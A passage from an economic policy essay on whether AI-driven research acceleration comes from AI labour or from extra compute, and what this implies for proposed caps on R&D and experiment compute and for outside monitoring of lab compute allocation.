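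So if chips are available, a forecast for the next year or so should include the effect of the extra compute bought because of AI. If chip supply stops growing, a forecast should count only AI's direct effect. Forethought's calculated ceilings, such as thirtyfold, also apply only to fixed compute and would rise as a laboratory bought more. The 44% isn't useful for either forecast because it is a share of past gains.

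Tadepalli argues that if extra research compute caused much of the acceleration, the caps on R&D and training compute that the AI Futures Project has proposed look more useful. That depends on how much progress would slow if AI stayed and the extra compute went away. In the example above, progress would fall from 2 to about 1.6, losing 42% of the increase. Of the usual three answers, the divided credit comes closest, because it gives compute a separate share of 36%.

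But a cap has the same effect whether the laboratory bought its chips because of AI, investors or customers. Halving experiment compute reduces research effort by 27% if compute has a weight of 0.45, and by 37% if the weight is 0.67. Even someone who fully accepts METR's 80% should therefore expect a cap to slow research. If labour and compute are strong complements, a cap becomes more restrictive as AI improves. With an elasticity of 0.5 and compute held at its starting level, no amount of uplift could raise research effort more than 2.2-fold.

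A cap on all R&D compute would also cover the inference that AI research agents run on. A laboratory would have to choose between running more agents and more experiments, so the cap would reduce both inputs. A cap on experiments alone would be weaker, and inspectors would have to distinguish experiments from other uses of the same chips. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor how it allocates compute. If they recorded experiment compute separately over time, they could also check whether it rose above its old trend when AI began to help.
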